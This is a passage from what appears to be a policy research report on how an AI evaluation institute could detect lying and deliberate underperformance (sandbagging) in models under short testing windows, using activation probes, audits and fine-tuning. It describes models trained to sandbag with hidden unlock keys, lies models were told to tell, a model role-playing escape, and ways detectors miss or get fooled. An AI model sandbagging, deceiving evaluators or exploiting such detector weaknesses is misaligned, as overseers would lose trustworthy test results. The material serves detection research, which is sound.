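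A plain linear probe was not good enough for this, because it missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts, which could run to about a million tokens. It probably missed the long attacks because it averages across the whole prompt. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about one nine-hundredth of the average, so the harmless text outweighs it. This linear probe may also have been weaker than it could have been. On public datasets, the team's version did much worse than logistic regression had done in earlier research, which the team blamed on training settings that suited larger probes.

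One fix is to use the highest score anywhere in the prompt instead of the average. A linear probe that took the peak of a running average missed 1.7% of the long attacks, but it also flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, because a longer text has more places where the score can jump by chance. Kramár and colleagues did better with a small neural network that scores overlapping windows of ten tokens, gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and reports the highest window score. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short text. Training a different probe on long prompts gave a similar result at 22 times the training cost.

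An institute would meet the same problem with transcripts of software agents, in which one false sentence may sit among hours of honest work. But it would need a different threshold from Google's. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, which makes sense for a product with many harmless users. An evaluator with a few thousand transcripts can check more false alarms to miss less.

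Google's window-based probe also cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as having Gemini 2.5 Flash read every prompt. Its weighted error rate was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. Sending Flash only the 8% of cases where the probe's score was uncertain gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. An institute could use the same arrangement to reduce the number of transcripts its staff have to read.

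### What the computing costs

Suppose an evaluator has 3,000 labelled transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. That is as many transcripts per model as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used in their largest tests of lie detection. For the example model, with its 100 billion active parameters, reading them takes

2 × 10^11 operations per token × 3,000,000 tokens = 6 × 10^17 operations

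At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that takes 1,500 seconds, or 25 GPU-minutes. Fitting the probe adds almost no time, because each pass over the 3,000 averaged vectors takes about 2 × 10^8 operations. A thousand passes take roughly as many operations as the model needs to read one more token.

Storage depends on the kind of probe. In a linear probe that averages its scores over a reply, the average of w·x + b over all the tokens equals w times the average x, plus b. The evaluator can therefore keep one averaged vector per transcript and discard the rest. At two bytes per number, the full set takes

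3,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 98 megabytes

A probe that looks for the highest-scoring window needs the activations of every token, which take up 98 gigabytes for the same transcripts. That is still manageable for one layer, but it is a much larger file to ask a developer to release.

The actual computing time will be higher than 25 GPU-minutes. Benchmarks published with *vLLM-Lens*, a tool for recording activations available from the British government's code repository, include a run of three lie-detection probes on 371 Roleplaying scenarios. With Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, this took 4 minutes 26 seconds on 16 GPUs, or about 71 GPU-minutes. Even if the model used every parameter and each sample had 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic alone would account for only 31 of those GPU-minutes. At the measured rate, 3,000 samples would take the same 16 GPUs about 36 minutes. If the model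 also has to write the replies, the time will depend on their length. In a separate test, recording activations from one layer slowed generation by only about 20%.

### Where the days go

The labelled dataset is usually the slowest part, especially for deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) call the lack of reliably labelled examples the main bottleneck in this research. A false statement is hard to label because it is not always deception. The model may be playing a liar because a prompt told it to, or it may have a trained reflex, as when researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes, in which case the statement is false but sincere. A probe trained on a mixture of these might learn to detect role-play instead of deception, and its score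 on similar test data would not reveal the mistake.

Training a probe to detect cyber misuse is easier because an expert can label a request by reading it. But a language model can read the request too, so the probe's main advantage in that case is that it takes less compute to run, which matters more to a company with millions of users than to an institute with a few thousand transcripts. Probes would add the most to a pre-release test on questions that can't be answered by reading the text, but those questions have the least reliable labels.

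An evaluator also has to choose a layer. This takes little extra computing, because one pass through the model produces the activations of every layer. If the example model had 100 layers, the averaged vectors for all of them would fill about 10 gigabytes. The evaluator can fit a probe to each layer and compare the probes by cross-validation, which means training on part of the examples, scoring the rest, and repeating with different parts. The final test data must stay out of this comparison, because the best of 100 probes will look better than it is if the evaluator picked it for its test score.

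Much of this work can happen before the institute has the model.

| Task | Before the testing window | Once the model is available |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Write and label them; rehearse on open-weight models | Remove questions the new model cannot answer; check that it lies when told to |
| Activations | Write the recording software; agree on layers and file formats with the developer | Run the examples and record the activations |
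| Weights and layer | Decide how to compare layers | Fit the probes and choose one |
| Threshold | Collect harmless text that resembles the planned tests | Score it and set the threshold |
| Testing | Prepare examples from unfamiliar settings | Measure detection and false alarms; read flagged transcripts |

Testers can reuse the examples for a new model, but they have to train the probe's weights again. If a developer shuffled the 16,384 activations throughout a model and rearranged its parameters to match, the model would produce exactly the same text, but an old probe would multiply the activations by the wrong weights. Separately trained models differ by far more than the order of their activations, and may not even have the same number of them. In UK AISI's package of ready-made probes, *lie_detectors*, each probe is made for one named model and comes with its own layer and threshold.

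A late checkpoint of the same model is less of a problem, because an old probe may still partly work after some further training. Cooney and colleagues nevertheless trained new detectors for each of their fine-tuned models. An institute that receives a new checkpoint can run its labelled examples again, compare the old probe with a new one, and reset the threshold. These steps take less than an hour of computing on a few GPUs, though someone still has to check the results.

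A team that had rehearsed all this could plausibly have a working probe within a day of receiving activations, and use a second day to test it. Without a dataset, the same team might use up a three-day window before it could start training. The team has the least control over how long it takes to get the activations. Goyal and colleagues note that developers resist giving access to a model's internals because they worry about trade secrets and privacy. Google's use of probes in production suggests that the technical obstacle is smaller, at least for a company that already reads activations from its own models.

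A narrower arrangement might be easier to negotiate. The institute could send its transcripts to the developer and receive only averaged activations from a few agreed layers, or a few hundred megabytes for 3,000 transcripts. Alternatively, the developer could fit the probe itself and return one score per transcript. Both options protect the model's weights, but they require the institute to show the developer some of its test material and trust the numbers it gets back.

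### Asking the right question in advance

A probe can detect only what its training examples were labelled for. A probe for lying, for instance, will not reveal that a model has learned to favour its developer's products unless the model also lies about it in a way the probe can detect. It may also miss kinds of lie that were absent from its training data. Evaluators who don't know what they are looking for need a method that can be trained without labels, such as a sparse autoencoder, which takes far more resources to prepare.

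This limitation is less serious for a government institute than for a researcher exploring an unfamiliar model, because the institute already knows many of its questions. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its trends report in December 2025, it had two years of test results, and it has tested successive models on the same broad subjects. It could maintain a labelled dataset for each recurring question and refit the probes whenever a new model arrives. Deliberate underperformance would be a suitable subject for one of these datasets, and AISI has already tried probes on it. AISI also lists lie detection among its open research questions, including whether several detectors together would beat a single probe.

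Evaluation awareness, or whether a model recognises that it is being tested, is another recurring question, but it is hard to turn into labels. An institute has examples of both simulated and real coding sessions, so it could train a probe to tell them apart. However, the probe might pick up on a feature of the simulator's writing that the model doesn't use. High accuracy would then show that the activations contain information about the difference, but not that the model has recognised a test or that recognition affects its behaviour.

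Evaluators can test whether a probe's direction, w, affects the model's behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model is running, a technique called steering. Bajwa and Poesio did this for three properties. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression gave the best detector, but the simple difference between averages was better at changing what the model did. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the reverse was true. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the most accurate probe has found the direction that most affects behaviour. Steering also requires white-box access.

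## How access, queries and computing substitute for one another in an audit

A probe needs activations, which developers are reluctant to share, and labelled examples, which take staff time to prepare. An institute short of one might be able to compensate with more of the other. The debate about audits has mostly been about access alone. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treated black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, while Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued for more. Most outside evaluators still get only black-box access, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues measured how far other resources can replace access.

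### How level curves work

The researchers varied three resources: access to the model, the number of queries, and the number of parameters in the auditor's probe, which they call compute. They chose several values for each, trained a probe at every combination, and recorded the best score. A level curve joins combinations with the same best score, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. Where a curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can substitute one for the other. Where it runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

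Only a researcher with every level of access and all the correct answers can draw these curves, so an institute would have to rely on curves from models that someone had already studied. A low score also doesn't prove that an auditor has too few resources, because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

Goyal and colleagues trained each combination 64 times, with different data splits and random starting points, and drew the curves through the best test score for each. The best score partly reflects luck, especially for the smallest probes, whose scores vary most. With 3,000 transcripts and only the text of Mistral's replies, one size of probe scored 0.806 at best but 0.777 on average. The lie-detection figures that follow are averages unless stated otherwise.

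### What one layer adds to lie detection

The lie-detection test used four open-weight models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies by these models. In the part used for training, a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and normally gets that statement right.

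The probe always received the user's question. At the lowest level of access it also received the reply. The next level added eight statistics about the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. After that came averaged activations from six depths, starting 97% of the way through the model and working back towards the input. The auditor had between 100 and 3,000 labelled transcripts per model, and the probe had between about 1,200 and 30,000 parameters for each level of access. With the largest probes, the average AUROC across the four models was:

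| Information available to the probe | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.863 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.904 |
| Also activations from one layer | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Also activations from five more layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

The first layer of activations added about 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The first layer helped most when examples were scarce, adding about 0.20 with 100 transcripts and 0.08 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. Logistic regression on the same inputs did about as well as the best small neural network, so an ordinary linear probe would have been enough.

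Across four models, a probe with one layer's activations and 100 transcripts scored 0.92 on average, while a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no activations scored 0.90. On average, then, thirty times as many transcripts did not make up for the missing layer. But this result depends heavily on Qwen, where the probe with the layer scored 0.983 and the one without it scored 0.884. The probe with the layer also scored higher on Llama (0.936 to 0.915), but the two were almost level on Gemma, and the probe with more transcripts scored higher on Mistral (0.883 to 0.849). Without Qwen, the averages would be 0.905 with the layer and 0.910 without it. An institute can't know in advance which of these models a new one will resemble. When both probes had 3,000 transcripts, however, adding the layer improved the score on all four models.

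Deeper layers also seemed to help with Mistral, but probably only because the researchers had compressed each layer's activations to 256 numbers to keep the probes small. When they ran logistic regression on Mistral's uncompressed activations, it scored 0.994 with one layer and 0.997 with all six.

The bigger problem is that the probe without activations received only word counts compressed to 128 numbers, so it had no good way to determine whether Bishkek is a city. A language model would have that information and could detect the lie from the reply. Part of the 0.13 may therefore come from knowledge of simple facts, which an auditor can get without access to the tested model's activations. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model that judged transcripts was the strongest detector overall in the original Liars' Bench tests. It failed on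 lies in which a model denied having some piece of knowledge, because the text doesn't show whether the model has it. An institute has most reason to ask for activations when it is testing for lies of this kind.

### New kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues also tested their probes, without retraining them, on three kinds of lie absent from the training data. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In the second, the model picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question of the same type. In the third, the model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally claims to be. Not every model had data for all three.

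With all six layers and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the new kinds. Of the new kinds, they did best on false self-descriptions, at about 0.80, perhaps because some of the system prompts in that test also told the model to lie. On wrong multiple-choice answers they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Without activations, the scores had been slightly higher, at 0.57 and 0.56. The researchers suggest that the extra detail in the activations let the probes learn quirks specific to lies the model was told to tell.

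More transcripts could also make transfer worse. With all layers available, the average score on new kinds of lie rose slightly from 0.695 with 100 transcripts to 0.701 with 300, then fell to 0.668 with 3,000. Averaged over the access levels that included activations, scores fell in seven of the eleven combinations of model and test set and rose in the other four. The data had only about 450 statements per model, each used in several transcripts, so the largest training sets mostly added more replies about the same statements. These results are therefore a poor test of what more varied data could do.

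Training probes on more varied data seems to help. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on one dataset at a time, using activations from the middle of Llama, and got an average AUROC of 0.983 on the same dataset but 0.732 on the others. When they trained on five datasets and tested on the one left out, the average was 0.850. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on all their kinds of example together did well on all of them. This shows that one probe can detect several known kinds of lie, but not that it would detect an unknown kind. More variety doesn't always help, however. Al Zami and colleagues also built a detector from Llama's activations while it played honest and deceptive characters. Adding 30 varied questions to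 the role-play gave a typical AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.904 for adding 30 questions of the original kind.

An institute that knows which kind of lie it is looking for can write a probe's training examples to match. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 with different prompts, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The choice of prompt pair, which told the model to be honest or dishonest, explained about 71% of the variation in scores. Across ten deception datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689 with the standard prompts and 0.797 with the best prompt for each dataset, chosen from a list of specific kinds of deception. The researchers picked those prompts after seeing the scores, so an institute choosing in advance should expect a smaller gain, though their tests on synthetic data suggest it would often still gain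 something.

Training on instructed lies raises another doubt, because an institute is mainly looking for lies that nobody asked for. The model in the audit experiment read the system prompt, so its activations may have contained traces of the instruction even though the probes never saw the prompt. A probe could then score well by detecting that the model had been told to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 with scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on the spontaneous ones, and probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on the instructed ones. The first figure is encouraging, though it comes from one model and from the choice of tokens that worked best. Spontaneous lies appear to be better training examples, but they take longer to collect,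 because the model has to lie without being told to and a person or another model then has to judge each reply.

Even a detector with a good AUROC may not catch many lies. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors on the same four models as the audit experiment. When they set each threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in a dataset, every detector missed more than half of the lies on every model. On lies in which the model denied knowledge, a probe at Llama's middle layer reached an AUROC of 0.936, yet at the benchmark's standard threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies. Treating every denial of knowledge as a lie, which requires no activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. When Goyal and colleagues tested their probes only on replies that denied knowledge, so that this shortcut no longer worked, the probes using all layers scored between 0.62 and 0.69.

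### Audits that need different resources

An auditor can answer some other questions without activations. In their fairness test, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an auditor estimate the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups of people, using between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs enough of them and a probe large enough to use them.

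Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In the manipulation test, which used 1,500 small classifiers, a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to notice. When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, however many queries the auditor made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, and seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still held details of the input that later layers had lost. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. These classifiers had only five inputs, so the figures may not apply to language models, but an institute that depends on a developer to run its transcripts and return activations has a similar problem.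 Activations from one layer near the output might be enough to look for lies, but the institute might then be less able to check that they belong to the transcripts it sent.

### What to ask for in a short window

An institute with a few days could therefore reasonably ask for the averaged activations of one layer, which is a narrower request than full white-box access. For the kind of lie in its training data, it would lose little without full access. If the developer refuses, word probabilities are a weaker alternative. With 3,000 transcripts, they raised the average score from 0.863 to 0.904.

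The institute would still have to decide which layer to request. Goyal and colleagues always added the layer near the output first, so their results don't show how well a middle layer works alone. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in scores on Gemma 2 and 5.8% on Llama 3.3. But the Gemma comparison covered just three layers, and a bad choice can make a probe fail. For denied knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama's 80 layers, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more suspicious than lies. The same training method gave 0.936 at layer 40. Requesting a middle layer as well as a late one would be a sensible precaution and add almost no computing.

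Labelling a few hundred varied transcripts would probably be a better use of time than labelling 3,000 similar ones. With one layer, going from 560 transcripts to 3,000 raised the average score only from 0.965 to 0.981, and with all the layers the larger training set gave worse results on new kinds of lie. If a person needs two minutes to label a transcript, 3,000 would take 100 hours, 560 about 19, and 100 about three. Access to activations could save specialists' time in this way if the labels require human judgement. The benchmark's transcripts already had labels, so the experiment didn't measure this saving.

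Such a request takes little computing. Running the roughly 20,800 training and test transcripts through all four models took 2.4 GPU-hours. Training the probes took 458 GPU-hours because there were 71,680 training runs of about 23 seconds each, and an institute would need only a few. The researchers measured compute by the size of the probe, so their results show that a larger probe helps little, but not how much an institute would gain from using the same GPUs to run more test scenarios or an interpretability method that needs more computing.

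Goyal and colleagues also did not measure calendar time, though they mention a six-day outside investigation at OpenAI and list audit length among the resources that others could study. They ran open-weight models on hardware they could use directly, so they never had to wait for a developer to approve a request or send back activations. With a closed model, a two-day delay would use up most of a three-day window, even if the computing took only minutes.

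## UK AISI's test of methods for detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would undermine much of a government institute's pre-release work, because its advice depends on test scores. If a model does badly on a hacking test on purpose, its developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. This could happen even if the model isn't scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer that tries to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and that training a model not to refuse requests may teach it to carry them out badly instead. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail. UK AISI ran the study with Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, to see whether a team with limited time could identify sandbagging models.

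Earlier in 2025, UK AISI instructed two open-weight models to underperform and tested whether monitors could detect it, including probes that read the models' activations. The institute's *Why we're working on white box control* reports that these deception probes worked extremely well on Llama-3.1-8B when the tasks were simple, while an automated monitor that read only the model's outputs struggled. Both did worse on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, partly because harder tasks cause more honest mistakes, which the probe had trouble distinguishing from deliberate ones. But accuracy also fell on simple tasks, and the institute could not yet explain why. *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom, Taylor and colleagues, July 2025) gives the details.

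The institute also searched transcripts from its past tests for models that reasoned openly about deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, and found none. It thought undetected sandbagging was unlikely but could not rule it out, since the search would have missed a model that wrote nothing about its intentions.

### Five models and two teams

The study was an auditing game, in which one team plants a hidden property in a model and another tries to find it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of the same size had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

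The red team had trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to underperform. Each had a hidden key that restored its ability, so the red team could prove that the model was underperforming. The other three had odd traits but were not deliberately underperforming. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple occasionally switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with 300 extra layers that did nothing, so it had 73 billion parameters but the ability of a much smaller model.

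In some ways the blue team had more access than an institute usually gets. It had the models' weights, their test results and all the transcripts, and it could change any input. It also had an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B that it knew was honest. But it didn't know how the red team had made the five models, and it couldn't compare them with one another, because a real tester would usually have only one model.

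In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, it had 80 more and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked examples. The total of 240 person-hours is seven and a half days for four people working eight-hour days, a little more than the six working days UK AISI probably had with Claude Opus 4.5. Divided among five models, it is 48 person-hours each, or a day and a half of the whole team's time. As in a real test, the team could prepare its methods before the timed work began.

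The blue team lost both phases. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Confidence that it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
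| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the team judged only Oak correctly, and it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. Its verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was 75% confident that Oak was holding back on the hacking puzzles but 92% confident that Oak was holding back on a reasoning test, which was wrong. In phase two, the team judged Cedar and Maple correctly. The team was probably less confident than its percentages suggest, since the rules rewarded high confidence.

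### Reading transcripts and changing prompts

The blue team relied mainly on black-box methods, reading transcripts by hand and with automated tools, including an AI agent that looked for suspicious mistakes. These tools had done fairly well in an easier trial game, where the team had 40 person-hours. In that game, the team caught one of two sandbagging models and gave the three honest, unmodified models sandbagging scores of only 15%, 15% and 30%.

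In the final game, the team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but saw signs of sandbagging in those of honest models. The agent thought Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on the science questions might be deliberate because it was so close to half. Yew's case is more worrying because Yew performs the same calculation as the trusted model the team had for comparison. The team expected a model of Yew's size to do better and took its ordinary failures as evidence of sandbagging. An institute could make the same mistake with a new model that is less capable than its developer's reputation suggests.

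Automated reading did find one thing the red team had missed. In one of 3,200 tic-tac-toe transcripts, Maple played a melodramatic character who threatened to escape and hunt down his captor. Transcript analysis may therefore be worth doing even if it can't establish whether a model is sandbagging.

The team also tried 16 system prompts, hoping that a sandbagging model would improve more than an honest one. But honest models often improved as much, sometimes in response to irrelevant text, and different models responded to different prompts. With five models and up to five tests each, there were as many as 400 combinations, and each test had at most 100 questions. A score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points, so some large gains will appear by chance among hundreds of comparisons. Maple's success at tic-tac-toe rose from 5% to 48% after it saw an example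 of a good game, which the team took as strong evidence of sandbagging. A simpler explanation is that the opponent always played the same way, so Maple could win by copying the moves.

### Probes and other uses of activations

Deception probes were arguably the best method in phase one. The blue team trained two for each model, one on a middle layer and one on the last, because it had no time to compare all the layers. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests compared with both ordinary chat and the trusted model, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, though its predictions would have been somewhat better if it had.

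The team had reasons to be cautious about the probe scores. Double negatives raised the scores of Baobab and Oak, and the team noticed this effect but could not remove it. Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with a very small set of harmless conversations. The difference disappeared when the researchers used a larger and more varied set after the game.

The probes failed completely on Oak, but a simple check kept the team from being misled. The team told each model to underperform and looked at whether the probe's scores rose as the test results fell. For Oak they did not, so the team disregarded that probe. This check can identify a probe that isn't working at all, but it can't establish that a probe will detect sandbagging nobody asked for.

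After the game, once they knew the answers, the researchers tried three more methods that work inside the model. Probes trained on examples of instructed sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes, and also failed to detect Oak. The researchers also used a ready-made sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B, the model from which the red team had made Cedar and Oak, and found features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal in both models. But the original Llama's strongest feature on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although it had refused nothing. A tester who saw this in an unfamiliar model might have wrongly concluded that it was sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and Bloom describe this part of the work as fairly quick and think a longer investigation might make sparse autoencoders look more useful.

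The third method, called fuzzing, adds random noise to a model's weights in the hope of disrupting whatever makes it underperform. The researchers measured the improvement ratio:

ξ = best accuracy at any noise level and random seed / average accuracy without noise

ξ averaged 1.094 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they performed well. Because the numerator is the best of many runs, ξ can exceed 1 by chance. It also rose when a model underperformed without doing so deliberately. Estimating ξ took a surprisingly large amount of computing.

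### Training on one worked example

In phase two the blue team used a training-based alternative to interpretability, which does not require understanding the model's activations. For each test, the team chose a question that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, answered correctly and the tested model usually got wrong. It fine-tuned the tested model on that one correct answer, repeating it up to 64 times and saving checkpoints. Then it reran the whole test with each checkpoint and kept the best score. One example is unlikely to teach a model much about hacking or chemistry, so a large gain suggests that the model already had the ability.

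This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Cedar's score rose from 31% to 59% on the hacking puzzles and from 75% to 92% on the reasoning test. Oak's rose from 28% to 64% on the hacking puzzles. The researchers found Oak's gain only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to set up training for tasks that use tools. The gain overstated how much Oak had been holding back, since its hidden key raised the score only to 41%.

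Honest models improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it, and the trusted model gained ten on the reasoning test. On tic-tac-toe, Maple went from 5% to 59% and Baobab from 28% to 98%, again because they could copy the winning moves. Without tic-tac-toe, the published scores separate sandbagging from honest performance fairly well. Models that had been holding back by eight points or more gained at least 17, while no honest result improved by more than ten. An evaluator could therefore have used a threshold of about 15 points, but this figure is based on seeing the results first, and there were only two sandbagging models, both made from the same Llama model.

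The worked example also has to come from the right test. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tests did not raise Oak's hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help with either. An institute would therefore need at least one example for every test on which it wanted to rule out sandbagging.

The training itself takes little computing. If the worked example is 2,000 tokens long, 64 repetitions on the example model take

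6 × 10^11 operations per token × 128,000 tokens ≈ 7.7 × 10^16 operations

or a little over three minutes on one GPU. The blue team used eight H200 GPUs because it needed their memory. Running the tests again costs more. Five checkpoints, each answering 200 questions at 2,000 tokens per answer, produce 2 million tokens. That would take at least 17 GPU-minutes. If a hacking exercise takes many hours per attempt, repeating it for five checkpoints could use up a three-day window.

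| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Result on Cedar and Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Black-box | Staff time to check suspicious passages | Missed Cedar; some evidence on Oak | Frequent |
| Changing prompts | Black-box | Hundreds of test runs | Missed Cedar; eight-point gain for Oak | Frequent |
| Deception probes | Activations | Validation and comparison text for each model | Detected Cedar; failed on Oak | From double negatives and a small comparison set |
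| Fuzzing | Weights | Many repeated test runs | Weak and inconsistent gains | Likely for any model performing below its best |
| One worked example | Fine-tuning | An example for each test, then repeated test runs | Restored both | Gains of up to ten points, and far more on tic-tac-toe |

Models that sandbag for reasons of their own might be easier to catch than Cedar and Oak, because they would probably have to reason about when to fail, whereas the red team trained the behaviour directly into Cedar and Oak. They might also be harder to fix, because a model that recognised training could perform well during it and go on underperforming elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that one example would always be enough to fix a model.

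### Later work on model internals

In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried a different approach on Cedar and Oak in *Introspection Adapters*. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The researchers train it on many fine-tuned copies of a model, each with known behaviours, then attach it to a copy they want to investigate. With the adapter attached, Cedar and Oak described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that had other hidden problems but did not sandbag. One such response would roughly double an evaluator's odds that a model was sandbagging, for example raising a 10% estimate to about 19%. The responses did not correctly describe what either model was doing.

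The adapter would also have to be built before the testing window, because building it takes a lot of work. This version drew on 582 fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.3-70B. It may work less well on a developer's finished model than on Cedar and Oak, whose behaviour was absent from the adapter's base model. In a test with two other hidden behaviours, 22% and 26% of responses disclosed the behaviour when the base model lacked it, but only 8% and 10% did when the base model had it throughout the adapter's training.

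Other researchers have tried to restore hidden ability by changing activations directly. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that sandbagging depended on a single direction in the activations. Setting that direction to its honest value at one suitable layer restored the models' full ability. To use this method on a new model, an evaluator would first have to find the direction and its honest value. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) has the same aim but intervenes on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

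Activations can also help detect deliberate underperformance when the evaluator knows which kind of task to check. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a very strong anomaly in the activations of a Gemma 2 model that failed multiple-choice questions on purpose. Finding the anomaly did not require anyone to read many of the model's answers. The researchers had included multiple-choice questions because a tester could easily anticipate them.

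False alarms are still a problem. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), a probe that perfectly separated a sandbagging model from the original model also flagged at least 99% of examples from two harmless fine-tuned versions. It had apparently learned to detect fine-tuning, which would make it useless for commercial models, since developers fine-tune all of them.

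### What would fit into three to eight days

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into training models on worked examples before testing them for dangerous capabilities. They see activation-based methods as a second layer of defence that needs more research. Their main argument is that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. This suits an institute that mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because it can report the higher score after training without deciding why the first score was low. Detection would still matter because a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in other ways, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out.

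According to the same article, outside testers don't always have permission to train a model. But this permission may be easier to negotiate than access to activations, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for their top level of access. A general promise of fine-tuning might not be enough, because the institute would need to train the model on correct answers to hacking or biology questions, which a developer's filters might reject, and then use the modified model without its usual safeguards.

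Worked examples may also be hard to obtain. The blue team could take them from a stronger model, but an institute testing the most capable model available may not have one. It could ask experts to write answers in advance, or use an older model's answer to a question that the new model fails. Open-ended research tasks may have no agreed correct answer. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training a reasoning model on another model's answers might disrupt its reasoning, so its score could fall for reasons unrelated to sandbagging.

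With three working days, an institute could plausibly use this method on one or two tests with short questions and clear answers, if it had the examples and permissions at the start. In 80 person-hours, the blue team did not have enough time to reach tool-based tasks or train Yew. An institute with eight days and only one model might also manage a hacking task, if each attempt was short. If it also had activations, it could train probes on the first day and use their scores to choose which tests should get a worked example.

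Taylor and Bloom recall that the blue team had too little time before the game to build its tools and decide which methods were most promising, and that everyone underestimated how long the work would take. Formatting also caused problems. The standard software for Mistral models can move system messages to a different place in a conversation, so a tester may record activations that differ from those that produced the model's answer. A closed model may have its own format, which the developer would have to supply in advance.

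If a developer refused to let the institute fine-tune its model, the developer could do the training itself and give the institute the modified version to test. The institute would have to reveal only one worked example per test. However, a low score could then mean either that the model lacked the ability or that the developer's training had been too weak to restore it.

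## Sparse autoencoders and what it takes to train one at frontier scale

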